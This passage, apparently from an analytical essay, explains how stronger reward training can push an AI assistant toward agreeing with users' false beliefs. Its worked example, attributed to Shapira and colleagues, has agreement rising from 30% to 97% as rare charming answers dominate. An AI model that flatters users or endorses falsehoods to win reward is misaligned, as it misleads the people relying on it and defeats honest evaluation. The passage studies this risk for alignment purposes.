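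The strength of training is the hardest difference to allow for. An engineer who slants his report to please the mayor may stop because he has scruples or tires of guessing what the mayor wants, whereas developers can keep training an assistant toward higher scores. Shapira and colleagues show that stronger training can reverse the effect of a reward that favours the truth on average. Suppose half of an assistant's answers agree with a false belief and half correct it. Corrections score 1 and agreeing answers score 0, except that one agreeing answer in a hundred is so charming that it scores 3. Training with a strength of 1 cuts agreement from 50% to 30%. A strength of 4 raises it to 97%, because the charming answers become almost all of the assistant's output. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would conclude that the reward was safe.
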